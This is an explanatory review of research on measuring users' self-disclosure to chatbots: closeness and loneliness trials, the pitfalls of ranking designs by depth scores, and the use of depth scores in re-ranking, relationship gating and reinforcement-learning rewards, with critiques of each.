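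Even with these problems, the result should make developers cautious about assuming that deeper disclosure will create closeness. The couples already had a relationship, the chat included someone who cared about the answer, and the questions came from a procedure designed to create closeness. If deeper disclosure didn't reliably raise closeness under those conditions without help from the listener, there is little reason to expect it to do so automatically with a chatbot.

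### Does closeness to a chatbot help?

People value closeness for its own sake, and between partners a rise in closeness is usually good. With a chatbot, a rise could be comforting, harmless or part of growing dependence. Researchers can't tell which from a closeness rating alone, so they have to measure what happens to people afterwards.

In the couples study, self-esteem and positive mood rose over the session, and the rise didn't differ significantly between the three versions, so the couples who disclosed least deeply seem to have gained about as much on these measures as the others. Vitality rose only in the two groups that disclosed more deeply, but both groups also had a warm and encouraging chatbot, which could make people feel livelier whatever they disclosed. People gave all of these ratings right after one conversation, when they may simply have been enjoying themselves.

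Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a much larger and longer test in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. One group got a daily personal prompt, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Another got impersonal prompts, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the third could talk about anything.

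The trial measured loneliness, time spent socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Dependence included distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. These measures make the trial more informative than one that measures only mood, because a chatbot could comfort people while making them dependent on it.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reports small effects in both directions. Compared with people who chose their own topics, those with personal prompts ended up lonelier (a coefficient of .03), but less dependent on the chatbot (−.06) and with less problematic use (−.03). Loneliness scores ranged from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of .77, so if the coefficient is in scale points, the increase is about 0.04 standard deviations, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

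The effect reported in the earlier version may not have been real. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, replaces the earlier findings and reports no significant main effects of the assigned conditions. People who cite this trial as evidence that personal conversations with chatbots cause loneliness or protect against dependence are relying on the earlier findings.

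Such effects can arise from one weakness of the original analysis, which compared people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot even though the assigned topic affected how long they spent. People who could talk about anything averaged 6.02 minutes a day, and those with personal prompts averaged 5.12. People who talk for ten minutes about an assigned prompt may differ from those who talk for ten minutes about whatever they like, perhaps by being lonelier or more conscientious. Matching the groups on time can therefore bring back differences between people that random assignment had removed.

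The lack of significant effects is informative because the trial was large. With about 327 people per topic, even a simple comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting values should make the test more sensitive. So a month of personal prompts probably didn't raise or lower average loneliness by much, though benefits to some people and harms to others could have cancelled out.

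The result is a little less reassuring for dependence and problematic use. Their starting values came from a survey after the first week of chatting, so the baseline already includes any effect from that week. Dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 then, which left little room for personal conversations to reduce it.

Most importantly, Fang and colleagues assigned topics, which don't determine how deeply people disclose. Someone given a prompt about gratitude can mention good weather, while someone free to choose a topic can confide about a divorce. The trial therefore tests the effect of inviting people to talk about themselves for a few minutes a day. If the invitation only slightly changed how deeply people disclosed, deep disclosure could have a larger effect than these results suggest.

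### People who chose to use the chatbot more

The revised paper found that using the chatbot more than the study required predicted worse outcomes, regardless of condition. In the first version, people who used it longer each day tended to be lonelier, socialize less, and show more dependence and problematic use by the end of the study.

Long conversations with a chatbot may take time away from friends, or people whose month went badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start accounts for those who were already lonely, but not for someone whose relationship ended in the second week. The random assignment can't distinguish between these explanations, because people chose how much to use the chatbot.

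Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more social attraction to it, tended to have worse outcomes. Social attraction is not the same as felt closeness, but it is probably the trial's nearest measure of it, and its link to worse outcomes runs against the assumption that closeness is good for people. Here too, the cause could run either way, since someone with few people to talk to has more reason to be drawn to a chatbot. The same is true of the link between companionship use and lower well-being on Character.AI.

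In a second trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned whether 183 people used a companion chatbot at all. Using one for 21 days had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. The trial had fewer than a fifth as many people as Fang and colleagues' trial, so it could more easily have missed a modest effect.

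Guingrich and Graziano's study also suggests that the effects may depend on how people see the chatbot. Participants with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see it as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had more impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting connection increases the chatbot's impact by leading people to see it as more humanlike. But they didn't assign people to see it that way, and a person who takes the chatbot seriously may both describe it as humanlike and believe that it affected their relationships.

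Neither trial supports the claim that feeling close to a chatbot generally benefits people, or shows that it generally harms them. The trials varied conversation topics and chatbot use, not how close people felt to the chatbot. A direct test would need to make one group feel closer to a chatbot than another while both spent the same amount of time with it, then follow both groups long enough to see changes in their lives.

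### When there is only a score

A developer who has only a depth score can claim that the scorer rated people's messages as deeper in one set of conversations than in another. If earlier checks show that the scorer is accurate for this kind of conversation, the developer can also claim that people disclosed more deeply. The score doesn't support the claim that they felt closer, because they may already have felt close before they disclosed, or the replies may have left them feeling ignored. It provides even less support for the claim that they were better off.

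A depth score still helps a reviewer find conversations to examine. If the nurse tells a chatbot something she has told nobody else, the reply matters more than it would after a complaint about the bus. The reviewer could then judge separately whether the chatbot understood her. Two chatbots that receive equally deep disclosures may respond very differently, and this separate judgment would show the difference.

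Adding an outcome measure can take only a few questions. The couples rated their closeness by choosing one of seven pictures, and Hong and colleagues used only two questions for each of their scales. A chatbot's developer could ask a sample of users whether they felt understood, then ask a few weeks later about loneliness, dependence and time with other people. Some users won't answer, and the lonely or dissatisfied may be the least likely to, so the results would need careful interpretation, but they would still be better evidence of benefit than depth scores.

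Developers would also have to repeat these checks when the chatbot changes. Suppose a company studied only couples who received partner prompts and found that those who disclosed most deeply also felt closest. It might then remove the prompts to shorten the conversation and use depth alone to check that nothing was lost. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, disclosure depth did not differ significantly between couples with and without those prompts, so the company could easily find no problem even though it had removed the part of the chatbot that seems to have brought people closer.

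## Disclosure depth as a measure of how well a chatbot performs

Researchers often use disclosure depth to decide which of several chatbot designs works best. They have different people talk to each design, score the transcripts and treat the highest-scoring design as the most successful. But the ranking can depend on how they calculate the score, and on features of the conversation that have little to do with how willing people are to open up.

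### From transcripts to a ranking

Researchers have to choose which messages to score. Scoring every message mixes the chatbot's messages with the user's. Scoring all the user's messages avoids this but includes greetings and requests for advice, which some designs elicit more than others. The strictest option is to score only the replies to questions that every chatbot being compared asks.

Researchers also have to choose how to average the scores. Suppose one person sends a chatbot 20 messages at depth 1, and another sends it two messages at depth 3. The average over all 22 messages is 1.18, but the average of the two people's own averages is 2. Averaging by person is usually better, because experiments assign people, not messages, to chatbots. Averaging by message gives talkative users more weight, and researchers who do it may mistakenly treat 22 messages from two people as 22 independent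 pieces of evidence.

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* shows how much such choices matter. The researchers randomly assigned people with career worries to one of three chatbots and analyzed results for 170 of them. A separate chatbot first asked each person about their worry. In the main conversation, one chatbot had no persona, another made brief, generic remarks about itself, and the third played an invented person who had overcome a similar worry. An LLM judge rated the depth of every turn from 0 to 3. The last column below combines the reported averages for users and chatbots, weighted by number of turns.

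| Chatbot in the main conversation | Felt bond (1–7) | User depth, preliminary chat | User depth, main conversation | Depth of all turns, main conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.89 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Generic remarks about itself | 3.25 | 1.59 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Matched persona | 4.26 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users felt the strongest bond with the matched persona but disclosed least deeply to it. If the average had included the chatbots' turns as well as the users', the matched persona would have ranked above the chatbot with no persona, whose own turns all scored 0.

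The matched persona's low score may not be due to the persona itself. The people assigned to it had already disclosed less deeply than the others in the preliminary chat, before they used it. Between the two conversations, their average depth fell by 0.61, compared with 0.64 for people whose chatbot had no persona, so by this measure the matched persona did no worse than no persona.

The researchers emphasize reciprocity, on which the matched persona does best. Its users disclosed deeply in 62.0% of their replies to its deep disclosures and 24.9% of their replies to its other turns. For the chatbot that made generic remarks, the figures were 42.5% and 45.4%. But the matched persona's lead comes partly from the low 24.9%, since users of the chatbot with no persona disclosed deeply in 37.7% of their replies. The 62.0% also depends on few turns, since the reported mean and standard deviation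 imply that at most about 40 of the persona's 351 turns were deep. The persona had 57 users, so some never received a deep disclosure. Those users count towards the 24.9% but not the 62.0%, and they may have been less open to begin with.

Anyone who picked a measure after seeing these results could rank the matched persona either best or worst of the three. Researchers should therefore choose the measure beforehand.

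### Does a chatbot that discloses get more in return?

Ravichander and Black (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested reciprocity on people who had asked Amazon's Alexa voice assistant to chat. Over three days, they randomly assigned 1,507 users to one of two chatbots. One disclosed from the start, answering the greeting with an anecdote about its day, while the other disclosed only later, about superficial topics such as films.

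They recorded whether each user turn contained a disclosure, not how deep it was. Direct answers didn't count, because the user hadn't volunteered anything. If the chatbot asked whether a user had seen a film, "yes" was not a disclosure, but adding that it was a favourite was. One person labelled the 319 conversations that users had rated, and a classifier trained on those labels handled the others.

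The fairest comparison is between replies to an early question that both chatbots asked. Users disclosed something in 56.5% of cases when the chatbot had just disclosed and in 35.5% when it hadn't. The classifier could have exaggerated this gap, because its inputs included whether the chatbot had just disclosed, so it could label identical replies differently. But in the hand-labelled conversations the figures were 62.6% and 44.4%, so the classifier probably didn't create most of the gap.

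Over whole conversations, users disclosed in 21.6% of their replies to the chatbot's disclosures and 7.4% of their replies to its other turns. This effect looks larger, but it is harder to interpret because the topic changed too. For example, the conversation included an optional word game that gave users little opportunity to disclose anything.

*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes a longer experiment, which Lee and colleagues first published in 2020. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan talked daily to one of three chatbots. All three chatbots asked the same journaling questions and, every other day, the same two sensitive questions, on subjects such as abuse or how the student would prefer to die. The chatbots disclosed nothing about themselves while asking these questions and differed only in their small talk.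 One disclosed a lot about itself, another disclosed a little, and the control chatbot made no small talk. Raters scored only the answers to the shared questions, using Barak and Gluck-Ofri's three scales.

On the sensitive questions, students disclosed feelings, but not information, significantly more deeply if their chatbot had disclosed a little or a lot. The groups' journals did not differ significantly on any of the three scales.

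Scoring only shared questions prevents the chatbot's own talk and its choice of questions from affecting the result. But the control group also had no small talk, so a friendlier conversation could explain the difference even if the chatbots' disclosures had no effect. Some students in that group felt they were talking to a stranger, and one compared the chatbot to a daily survey. Comparing the two chatbots that made small talk reduces this problem, and the difference in disclosure of feelings between those groups was not significant.

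The study had about 16 students per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Its significant results may also look more certain than they are, because the analysis seems to treat each student's many answers as independent. Together, the two experiments give fairly good evidence that people volunteer more to a chatbot that talks about itself, but little evidence that they disclose more deeply when its disclosures are deeper.

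### When one chatbot asks more personal questions

A chatbot can raise its users' average disclosure depth just by asking more personal questions. Suppose two chatbots each ask ten questions, and people are equally open with both. On a scale from 0 to 3, their answers average 2 for personal questions and 0.5 for ordinary ones. The chatbot that asks more personal questions will then have the higher average, even though people are no more open with it.

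| | Personal questions | Ordinary questions | Mean depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 8 | 2 | (8 × 2 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.7 |
| Chatbot B | 2 | 8 | (2 × 2 + 8 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8 |
| Either chatbot, asking the same ten questions | 5 | 5 | (5 × 2 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.25 |

Chatbot A scores more than twice as high as chatbot B, although nobody was more open with chatbot A. The difference disappears when both ask the same ten questions.

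The mix of questions can also hide a real difference. If people answered chatbot B a little more openly, with averages of 2.2 and 0.7, its score would rise only to 1.0, still far below chatbot A's 1.7. But if both chatbots asked the same ten questions, chatbot B would score higher, 1.45 to 1.25.

In the persona experiment, all three groups disclosed more deeply in the preliminary chat than in the main conversation, although the preliminary chatbot was told to gather background information and not to offer advice, emotional support or solutions. It got the highest depth scores in the study by asking people what was worrying them. They probably also had less need to explain the worry again in the main conversation.

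*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) draws on experiments that controlled the questions and varied who asked them. In the largest, 61 people each answered two questions from a humanoid robot, two from a smart speaker and two from a person, for a total of 366 answers. The robot and the speaker followed scripts, and the person followed a strict protocol. The questions came from the same few topics, such as work-life balance and health, so no partner gained an advantage by asking about more private subjects.

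A test with fixed questions will miss a chatbot's skill at choosing what to ask or following up on answers. An alternative is to let the chatbots talk freely and record how people came to disclose. *From Small Talk to Rapport* labels each utterance as prompted or unprompted, so readers can check whether people volunteered more or only disclosed more when asked. Ravichander and Black's rule of ignoring direct answers serves a similar purpose, though it misses one-word answers that reveal something private.

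### Length, novelty and self-selection

A design that makes people write longer messages doesn't always lead to higher depth scores. Students who talked to Lee's two disclosing chatbots wrote longer journal entries than the control group, but raters didn't score them as significantly deeper. Alexa users whose chatbot disclosed early averaged 4.4 words per turn, and the others averaged 4.0. This difference wasn't significant, so length is unlikely to explain why the first group disclosed more often.

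Researchers should report message length alongside disclosure depth, but they shouldn't compare only messages of equal length, because people often need more words to reveal more. If a chatbot helps someone write three honest sentences instead of one, the extra sentences are part of its effect.

Novelty can also raise scores temporarily. Lee's students wrote longer journal entries in the first ten days than later, and they disclosed feelings more deeply on days 2 to 6 than on several days towards the end. They may have lost interest or run out of new things to say. A decline like this would favour a new chatbot over one that people have used for a year, but it wouldn't favour any chatbot if all of them were equally new to their users. A short trial can also miss a real difference. Students in the three groups disclosed their thoughts about equally deeply in the first week of sensitive questions,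 and the groups began to diverge only around day 9.

A higher score may also reflect who uses a chatbot. Alexa users who disclosed something at the very beginning went on to disclose in 24.6% of their turns, compared with 9% for everyone else. They also had longer conversations, and more of them tried the word game (34.7%, against 25.1% of the others), which suggests they were keener to interact in general. If people like this are more likely to choose an app's companion mode, that mode will get deeper disclosures even if it makes nobody more open.

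Random assignment prevents this problem at the start of an experiment, but people can still leave. A chatbot that drives away reserved users will have a higher average disclosure depth among those who remain. Exclusions can have the same effect if they depend on what happened in the conversation. The persona experiment excluded people whose conversations had strayed from their original worry, and a chatbot's design could affect how often that happens. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many people left or were excluded under each design, and how deeply those people had disclosed.

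### What people report and what they write

Researchers can also ask people about their own disclosure. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) did this in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, with 127 people who each had two short chatbot conversations a day apart, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies and tastes. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a stranger that would forget everything, and to the rest as a companion that would remember. The companion version also displayed the first conversation above the second. Everyone answered the same questions, but the order of the topics varied.

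People who began with the emotional questions felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger (an average of about 5.9 out of 7) than to the companion (about 5.2). For people who began with hobbies, comfort did not differ significantly between the two, but they enjoyed the later emotional conversation more with the companion (5.70) than with the stranger (4.77). The better design therefore depended on what people had already talked about and on whether the goal was comfort or enjoyment.

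Cox and colleagues chose to measure perceptions, and they counted participants' words without reading the messages, so the study doesn't show that people told the stranger more. Answers to the emotional questions averaged 86 words with the stranger and 73 with the companion, a difference that wasn't significant. Word count would also be a poor substitute for depth here, because people who thought chatbots were more intelligent wrote shorter answers even though they felt closer to their chatbot and enjoyed talking to it more.

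Self-reports and transcripts can disagree because people know what they left out. One participant admitted giving the companion some vague answers about personal relationships, and a scorer can rate only what the transcript contains. But self-reports can also hide differences between chatbots, since most people like to think of themselves as open and honest. In this study, average honesty ratings were around 6.5 out of 7 whichever chatbot people used.

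How people feel about a chatbot also doesn't always match how much they tell it. Students who used Lee's chatbot that disclosed the most rated their intimacy with it at 4.93 out of 7 after the first week and 5.87 after the third, but students generally revealed less about their feelings in their journals over the weeks. Ravichander and Black found almost no correlation (.01) between how much users disclosed and how willing they were to talk to the chatbot again.

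None of these comparisons pairs a person's account of how much they disclosed with a depth score for the same conversation. *The Rise of AI Companions* comes close, but its questionnaire measures how comfortable people feel sharing things with chatbots in general. A direct test would be to ask people straight after a conversation what they had revealed and held back, then score the transcript for depth.

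### When deeper disclosure is a fair goal

Depth is a fair measure when a conversation is meant to get information that people find hard to share, as in a clinical intake. Lee points out that counsellors often need months to build enough trust for deep disclosure, and hopes that chatbots could speed this up. Suppose two intake chatbots ask the nurse about her mood, and she tells one that she is a bit tired and the other that she cries before every shift. The second has done better, because a clinician now knows what she needs help with. Depth is also a fair measure in survey interviews about drinking or debt, since shallow answers may leave out what the researchers want to measure.

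The answers a chatbot elicits have to be relevant and true. An intake chatbot that gets a patient to talk about a divorce but misses a drug allergy has failed, however deep the conversation was. Its developers should count how many of the necessary facts it collected and, where possible, check them against records.

People also need to know who will read their answers. In a later phase of Lee's study, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional and asked students to share their answers with them. Within each group, students continued to disclose to the chatbot about as deeply as before. This is encouraging for clinical use, but Lee excluded anyone whose questionnaire score suggested a serious mental health problem, so the result may not apply to the people who most need an intake.

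Ranking chatbots by how much people disclose to them can also favor one that deceives people. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, participants talked to one chatbot they knew was a chatbot and another they believed was human. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, the 22 participants disclosed more to the supposed human, although both chatbots followed the same script.

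Treating depth as success for a companion app, a tutor or a general assistant assumes that disclosing more is good for the user. Someone who asks for help with a work schedule and ends up describing her marriage may be relieved, or may wish she had said less. A good conversation also doesn't always have to go deeper. Liang and colleagues, for instance, included a chatbot that adapted its own disclosures to the user's level.

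Ranking chatbots by disclosure depth assumes that deep disclosure is a success. Researchers can test this assumption with experiments that measure whether deep disclosure helps, harms or makes no difference. For example, *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Ho, Hancock and Miner, 2018) compared the effects of emotional and factual disclosures on people who believed they were talking to either a chatbot or a person.

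## Disclosure scores that choose the chatbot's replies

A disclosure score can also influence what the chatbot writes next in the conversation it measures. The weakest method is matching, in which the chatbot adjusts how much it says about itself to the user's level of disclosure. In re-ranking, the model writes several replies and the software uses the score to pick one. Gating uses the score to decide when a chatbot may move to a more personal stage of a relationship. Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward in training, which changes the model itself.

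Matching, re-ranking and gating work outside the model, so a developer can switch them off. If the developer instead uses the score as a reward to train the model, the changes in its behavior remain after the scorer is removed.

### Matching the user's level

Liang and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of four chatbots for conversations about films and the pandemic, with between 85 and 106 users per chatbot. Three of the chatbots had a fixed limit on how deeply they disclosed. One gave only facts about itself, one added opinions, and one added both opinions and feelings. The fourth, the adaptive chatbot, started with facts and then matched the deepest level the user had reached so far, which required scoring the user's disclosure live.

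To detect the user's level, the researchers trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, and added rules to catch the exclamation marks, emojis and interjections that their coding scheme counts as emotional. Its average F1 score over the four labels was .82, and most of its mistakes were between neighbouring levels. But the researchers had only about 150 sentences to test it on, and few of those were emotional.

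The adaptive chatbot follows the user's highest level, so its ceiling never falls. If the classifier wrongly found emotion in 5% of turns, it would do so at least once for about 30% of users over seven turns (1 − .95⁷ = .30). From then on, the chatbot would talk about its feelings with those users. A sincere "wow!" about a film has the same lasting effect, even if the user goes back to one-word answers.

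People rated the adaptive chatbot as less warm than the emotional one on both topics, and less warm than the one with opinions when the topic was films. Overall, it did about as well as the factual chatbot or slightly better. Liang and colleagues suggest that it seemed passive because it waited for the user to go first. It may also have behaved much like the factual chatbot for many people. With the other chatbots, users usually disclosed one or two levels less deeply than the chatbot did, so a chatbot that opens with facts and waits for the user could easily keep to facts.

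The study doesn't show whether matching makes people disclose more or less, because its analysis of reciprocity covers only the three fixed chatbots. Matching does let the user decide how personal the conversation gets, an advantage that ratings of warmth wouldn't measure. Liang and colleagues also point out that a live classifier could keep a chatbot from getting personal in settings where it should stay neutral.

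### Picking one reply out of several

Soni, Cowan and Wade (2021), in *Enhancing Self-Disclosure In Neural Dialog Models By Candidate Re-ranking*, gave the score more control. They worked with DialoGPT, an early conversational model, and left its training alone. For each message, their system does the following:

1. DialoGPT generates 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in response to the message, choosing each one at random from the likelier options.
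2. The software cuts this text wherever the model has produced a marker for the end of a text. Each piece is a candidate reply.
3. Bak and colleagues' topic model labels the disclosure level of each candidate.
4. The software sends the first candidate that has the level the developer asked for.

So the system doesn't really rank anything. It takes the first reply that qualifies, even if a later one would answer the message better.

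Soni and colleagues asked for medium disclosure, meaning personal but not sensitive information. They tested the system on opening lines from two collections, DailyDialog (everyday dialogues) and Switchboard (spoken conversations).

| | DailyDialog, plain | DailyDialog, re-ranked | Switchboard, plain | Switchboard, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with medium disclosure | 39.2% | 97.6% | 33.9% | 95.2% |
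| Different words as a share of all words | .23 | .17 | .22 | .17 |
| Different word pairs as a share of all pairs | .75 | .67 | .73 | .67 |
| Average length | 9.85 | 11.03 | 10.17 | 10.94 |

The jump in disclosure is less impressive than it looks, because the same topic model chose the replies and measured them. The system failed only when no candidate reply qualified. If each candidate independently had the plain system's 39.2% chance of qualifying, seven or eight candidates would reach 97.6%. The same number would bring Switchboard to about 95%. Roughly that many ten-word replies fit in 100 tokens, so drawing several ordinary replies and keeping one that talks about "I" or "my" would give about the same results.

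The share of different words in the chatbot's replies fell, only partly because the replies were longer. Even if the extra length had added no new words, the share would have dropped only to about .20. The rest of the drop probably comes from the chatbot repeatedly choosing similar sentences about itself. But entropy, another measure of variety, rose slightly.

Soni and colleagues conclude that the replies stayed relevant because measures comparing them with the replies in the datasets changed little. But those measures were already close to zero, so they could not have shown much harm. A good answer to one of the published prompts, "Hello is John in", need not mention the speaker, but the system would pass over "He's out until six" if a later candidate contained some personal information.

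The score in this experiment rated the chatbot's statements about itself, which were all invented. No user read these statements, and Soni and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. People can find such statements odd. When Liang and colleagues' chatbot mentioned being stuck at its house, one participant replied, "I didn't know chatbots had a house!"

Using re-ranking to deepen the user's disclosures would be harder, because the software has to choose a reply before the user answers it and so would need to predict the answer's depth. Pei and Jurgens's model already makes this kind of prediction for questions. But re-ranking can only choose among the replies the chatbot produces, so it won't help if none of them would draw a personal answer.

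### Relationship stages with a depth threshold

Gating uses the score to guide the chatbot's replies over weeks instead of turns. *Relationship Management System* (Sedoshkin, 2025) proposes a framework that divides the relationship between a user and a chatbot into ten stages, five of growth and five of decline. After each session, software estimates the user's trust, engagement and depth of disclosure. A new user moves from the first stage to the second after at least three sessions with a trust score of 3 out of 10. To move from the third stage to the fourth, they need a trust score of 6.5 and a depth score of 7. Each stage has its own instructions for the chatbot, including suggested questions and a limit on how personal it may get.

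A depth score can protect users or pressure them, depending on how a developer uses it. A developer can use the score to limit how personal the chatbot's questions get, so that it doesn't ask a new user about her worst memory. But if users need a minimum score to reach the next stage, they have to disclose deeply to advance.

One safeguard in Sedoshkin's framework is that the chatbot should never go deeper than the user has led it. Yet avoiding a topic adds up to 1.5 points to a ten-point score for the risk that the relationship is declining, and using the chatbot less often adds up to 2. If the score gets high enough, the chatbot starts a recovery programme, whose success is measured partly by whether the user has returned to topics they had avoided. The framework would therefore treat a user's decision not to discuss her marriage as a problem to solve.

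The framework is better read as a design proposal than a tested system. The paper describes a four-week trial, but its table of participants has placeholders where the numbers of users should be. The results also conflict. The average error for disclosure depth is .49 in the text but .80 in the table. The accuracy score for predicting decline, where 1 is perfect, is .91 in one place and 1.00 in another. These figures can't show whether gating helps users.

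### Depth as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs an exact target. Let D(*x*) be the disclosure score of a message *x*. In turn *t*, the chatbot sends *c*<sub>t</sub> and the user answers with *u*<sub>t</sub>. There are at least five ways to turn D into a reward:

- Depth of the user's next message: *r*<sub>t</sub> = D(*u*<sub>t</sub>)
- Rise in depth: *r*<sub>t</sub> = D(*u*<sub>t</sub>) − D(*u*<sub>t−1</sub>)
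- Sum over a conversation of *T* turns: *R* = D(*u*<sub>1</sub>) + D(*u*<sub>2</sub>) + … + D(*u*<sub>T</sub>)
- Closeness to a chosen level *L*: *r*<sub>t</sub> = −|D(*u*<sub>t</sub>) − *L*|
- The chatbot's own depth: *r*<sub>t</sub> = D(*c*<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose the nurse opens with the bus message, which scores 0. Over the next three turns she sends the nights message (1), the car message (3) and "Thanks, good night" (0). The next-message rewards are 1, 3 and 0, which sum to 4. The rises are 1, 2 and −3, which sum to 0. With *L* set to 1, the rewards for closeness to *L* are 0, −2 and −1.

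Training only on the next-message reward teaches the policy to produce whatever reply gets the deepest answer immediately, while training on the sum can teach it to produce a reply that gets a shallow answer now but tends to lead to deeper ones later. Developers usually choose something in between by multiplying each later reward by a discount, a number from 0 to 1, once for every turn of delay. A discount of 0 counts only the next message, and a discount of 1 counts all messages equally.

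Summing depth scores also rewards longer conversations. Twenty messages at depth 1 total 20, while five messages at depth 3 total 15. Dividing by the number of messages removes this advantage, but then every shallow message, such as "Thanks, good night", lowers the reward.

Rewarding a rise seems to encourage gradual progress, but without a discount the middle of the conversation cancels out:

(D(*u*<sub>1</sub>) − D(*u*<sub>0</sub>)) + (D(*u*<sub>2</sub>) − D(*u*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + (D(*u*<sub>T</sub>) − D(*u*<sub>T−1</sub>)) = D(*u*<sub>T</sub>) − D(*u*<sub>0</sub>)

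Only the first and last messages affect the total. It is 0 here because the nurse ended by saying good night, even though she had told the chatbot something she had told nobody else.

Closeness to a level is the only one of these targets that penalizes going too deep, but it does so whether or not the chatbot caused the depth. The car message scores −2 even if she brought it up herself, so a chatbot trained on this reward could learn to steer away from people who need to talk. Penalizing the chatbot for overly intimate questions instead would avoid that. Somebody also has to choose *L*, and a sensible level for a clinical intake would be far too high for a chatbot that helps with schedules.

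As with averages, the unknown spacing between levels can change the result. Suppose one reply always gets an answer at level 2, while another gets level 1 half the time and level 3 half the time. Both score 2 on average. If the developer had numbered the top level 5 instead of 3, the second reply would average 3, and training would favour occasional confessions over steady personal talk.

The chatbot's own depth is the easiest target because a model can raise it without help from a user. Raising it deepens users' disclosures only if they reciprocate, and they don't always. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, people who worked with a robot that disclosed a lot had about 37% lower odds of reaching a higher level of disclosure than people whose robot disclosed little. The difference seems to come mostly from things people said unprompted, since it nearly vanished when the robot had prompted them.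 This single result is only just statistically significant (p = .042), and it conflicts with the experiments on Alexa users and Japanese students. Still, a policy trained on D(*c*<sub>t</sub>) could get a high reward while its users disclosed less.

### Rewarding a simulated client's disclosures

The closest published example of training on users' disclosures comes from Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*. Their chatbot conducts a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy in eleven stages, from greeting the client to asking for feedback. At each turn, a trained policy picks one of seven therapist intentions, such as clarifying something or encouraging the client to let out feelings. GPT-4o-mini then writes a reply that follows it. GPT-4o-mini also plays the client, who has either anxiety or depression. The reward for each turn is:

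*r*<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × self-disclosure − 0.001 × turns spent in the stage

Relevance combines how well the reply fits the client's message with how well it serves the goal of the stage. Self-disclosure is the number of times the client uses a first-person pronoun or mentions things like family, work and past experiences, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

This next-message reward counts features such as pronouns and mentions of relatives instead of measuring depth. "I think I left my keys at my mum's" has four pronouns and a relative, so it would probably score higher than "I attempted suicide when I was younger." Zhang and colleagues describe the count as a measure of openness and engagement, which is fairer than calling it a measure of depth.

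Relevance can add twice as much to the reward as disclosure, although both have a weight of 0.5. As the paper defines them, relevance is the sum of two probabilities and can reach 2, while disclosure can't exceed 1, so disclosure contributes at most a third of the maximum reward. The penalty for long stages is only 0.01 on the tenth turn, so nearly every extra turn adds to the total. A separate controller keeps sessions from dragging on by moving to the next stage when the client's reply meets the current goal or when the stage reaches its limit of two to ten turns. This is a form of gating that limits what the reward can do, and it seems to have worked, since Zhang and colleagues report that sessions were efficient.

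The paper reports that simulated clients were more open and engaged with its chatbot than with six alternative systems. However, one of the outcome measures is the count used as the training reward, and none of the alternatives was trained on it. The result shows that training raised the count, but it is weak evidence that clients became more open in any other sense.

Another outcome, the drop in distress, is the client's distress at the start of the session minus their lowest distress during it. A client who briefly felt better but ended the session worse than they started would still show an improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that their findings don't demonstrate clinical effectiveness.

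### Rewarding what the user had withheld

A disclosure reward can also depend on how much of the hidden information a chatbot has found. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to question people as a lawyer would. In this method, called reinforcement prompt selection, the policy chooses which instruction a language model receives before it writes the next question. The instructions describe different styles, including open-ended, precise, cross-checking and confrontational questioning.

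The reward is the share of the remaining gap between the known facts and the full set that the chatbot closes in one turn:

*r*<sub>t</sub> = (gap before the turn − gap after the turn) / gap before the turn

If the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6, the reward is 0.25. If it shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is 0.5, although the improvement is half the size. Wang and colleagues chose this form to keep the reward from shrinking late in a conversation. It also gives the largest rewards for the last facts, which are likely to be the ones the user least wants to reveal.

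The users were simulated defendants based on 1,000 Chinese criminal cases. A language model extracted the facts of each case and labeled each fact as helpful, harmful or neutral for the defendant. The simulated defendants were told to answer truthfully about helpful and neutral facts, but to reveal a harmful one only if asked about it directly. By the end of the ten-round conversations, the trained policy scored higher than any single questioning style and two other automatic methods of improving instructions. When the cases included more detail, the policy and the open-ended style started behind the others but later overtook them.

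The measure behind these results matches each fact the chatbot has collected to the true fact it most resembles, then averages the similarities. A chatbot that had learned one true fact and nothing else could get a perfect score. The measure therefore rewards accuracy more than completeness, and it can't show that the policy uncovered more of what clients were hiding. The paper also uses this similarity as the "gap" in its reward formula, which would reward the chatbot for moving away from the truth, though the code presumably reverses it.

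Hidden facts relate more closely to the sensitivity of a disclosure than to its depth. Wang and colleagues define the harmful kind as information that could damage a person's image, legal standing or well-being, and the reward has no term for how personal a fact is. The reward would also be the same whether the policy was used by a defence lawyer, who needs these facts to help a client, or by an insurer looking for a reason to refuse a claim.

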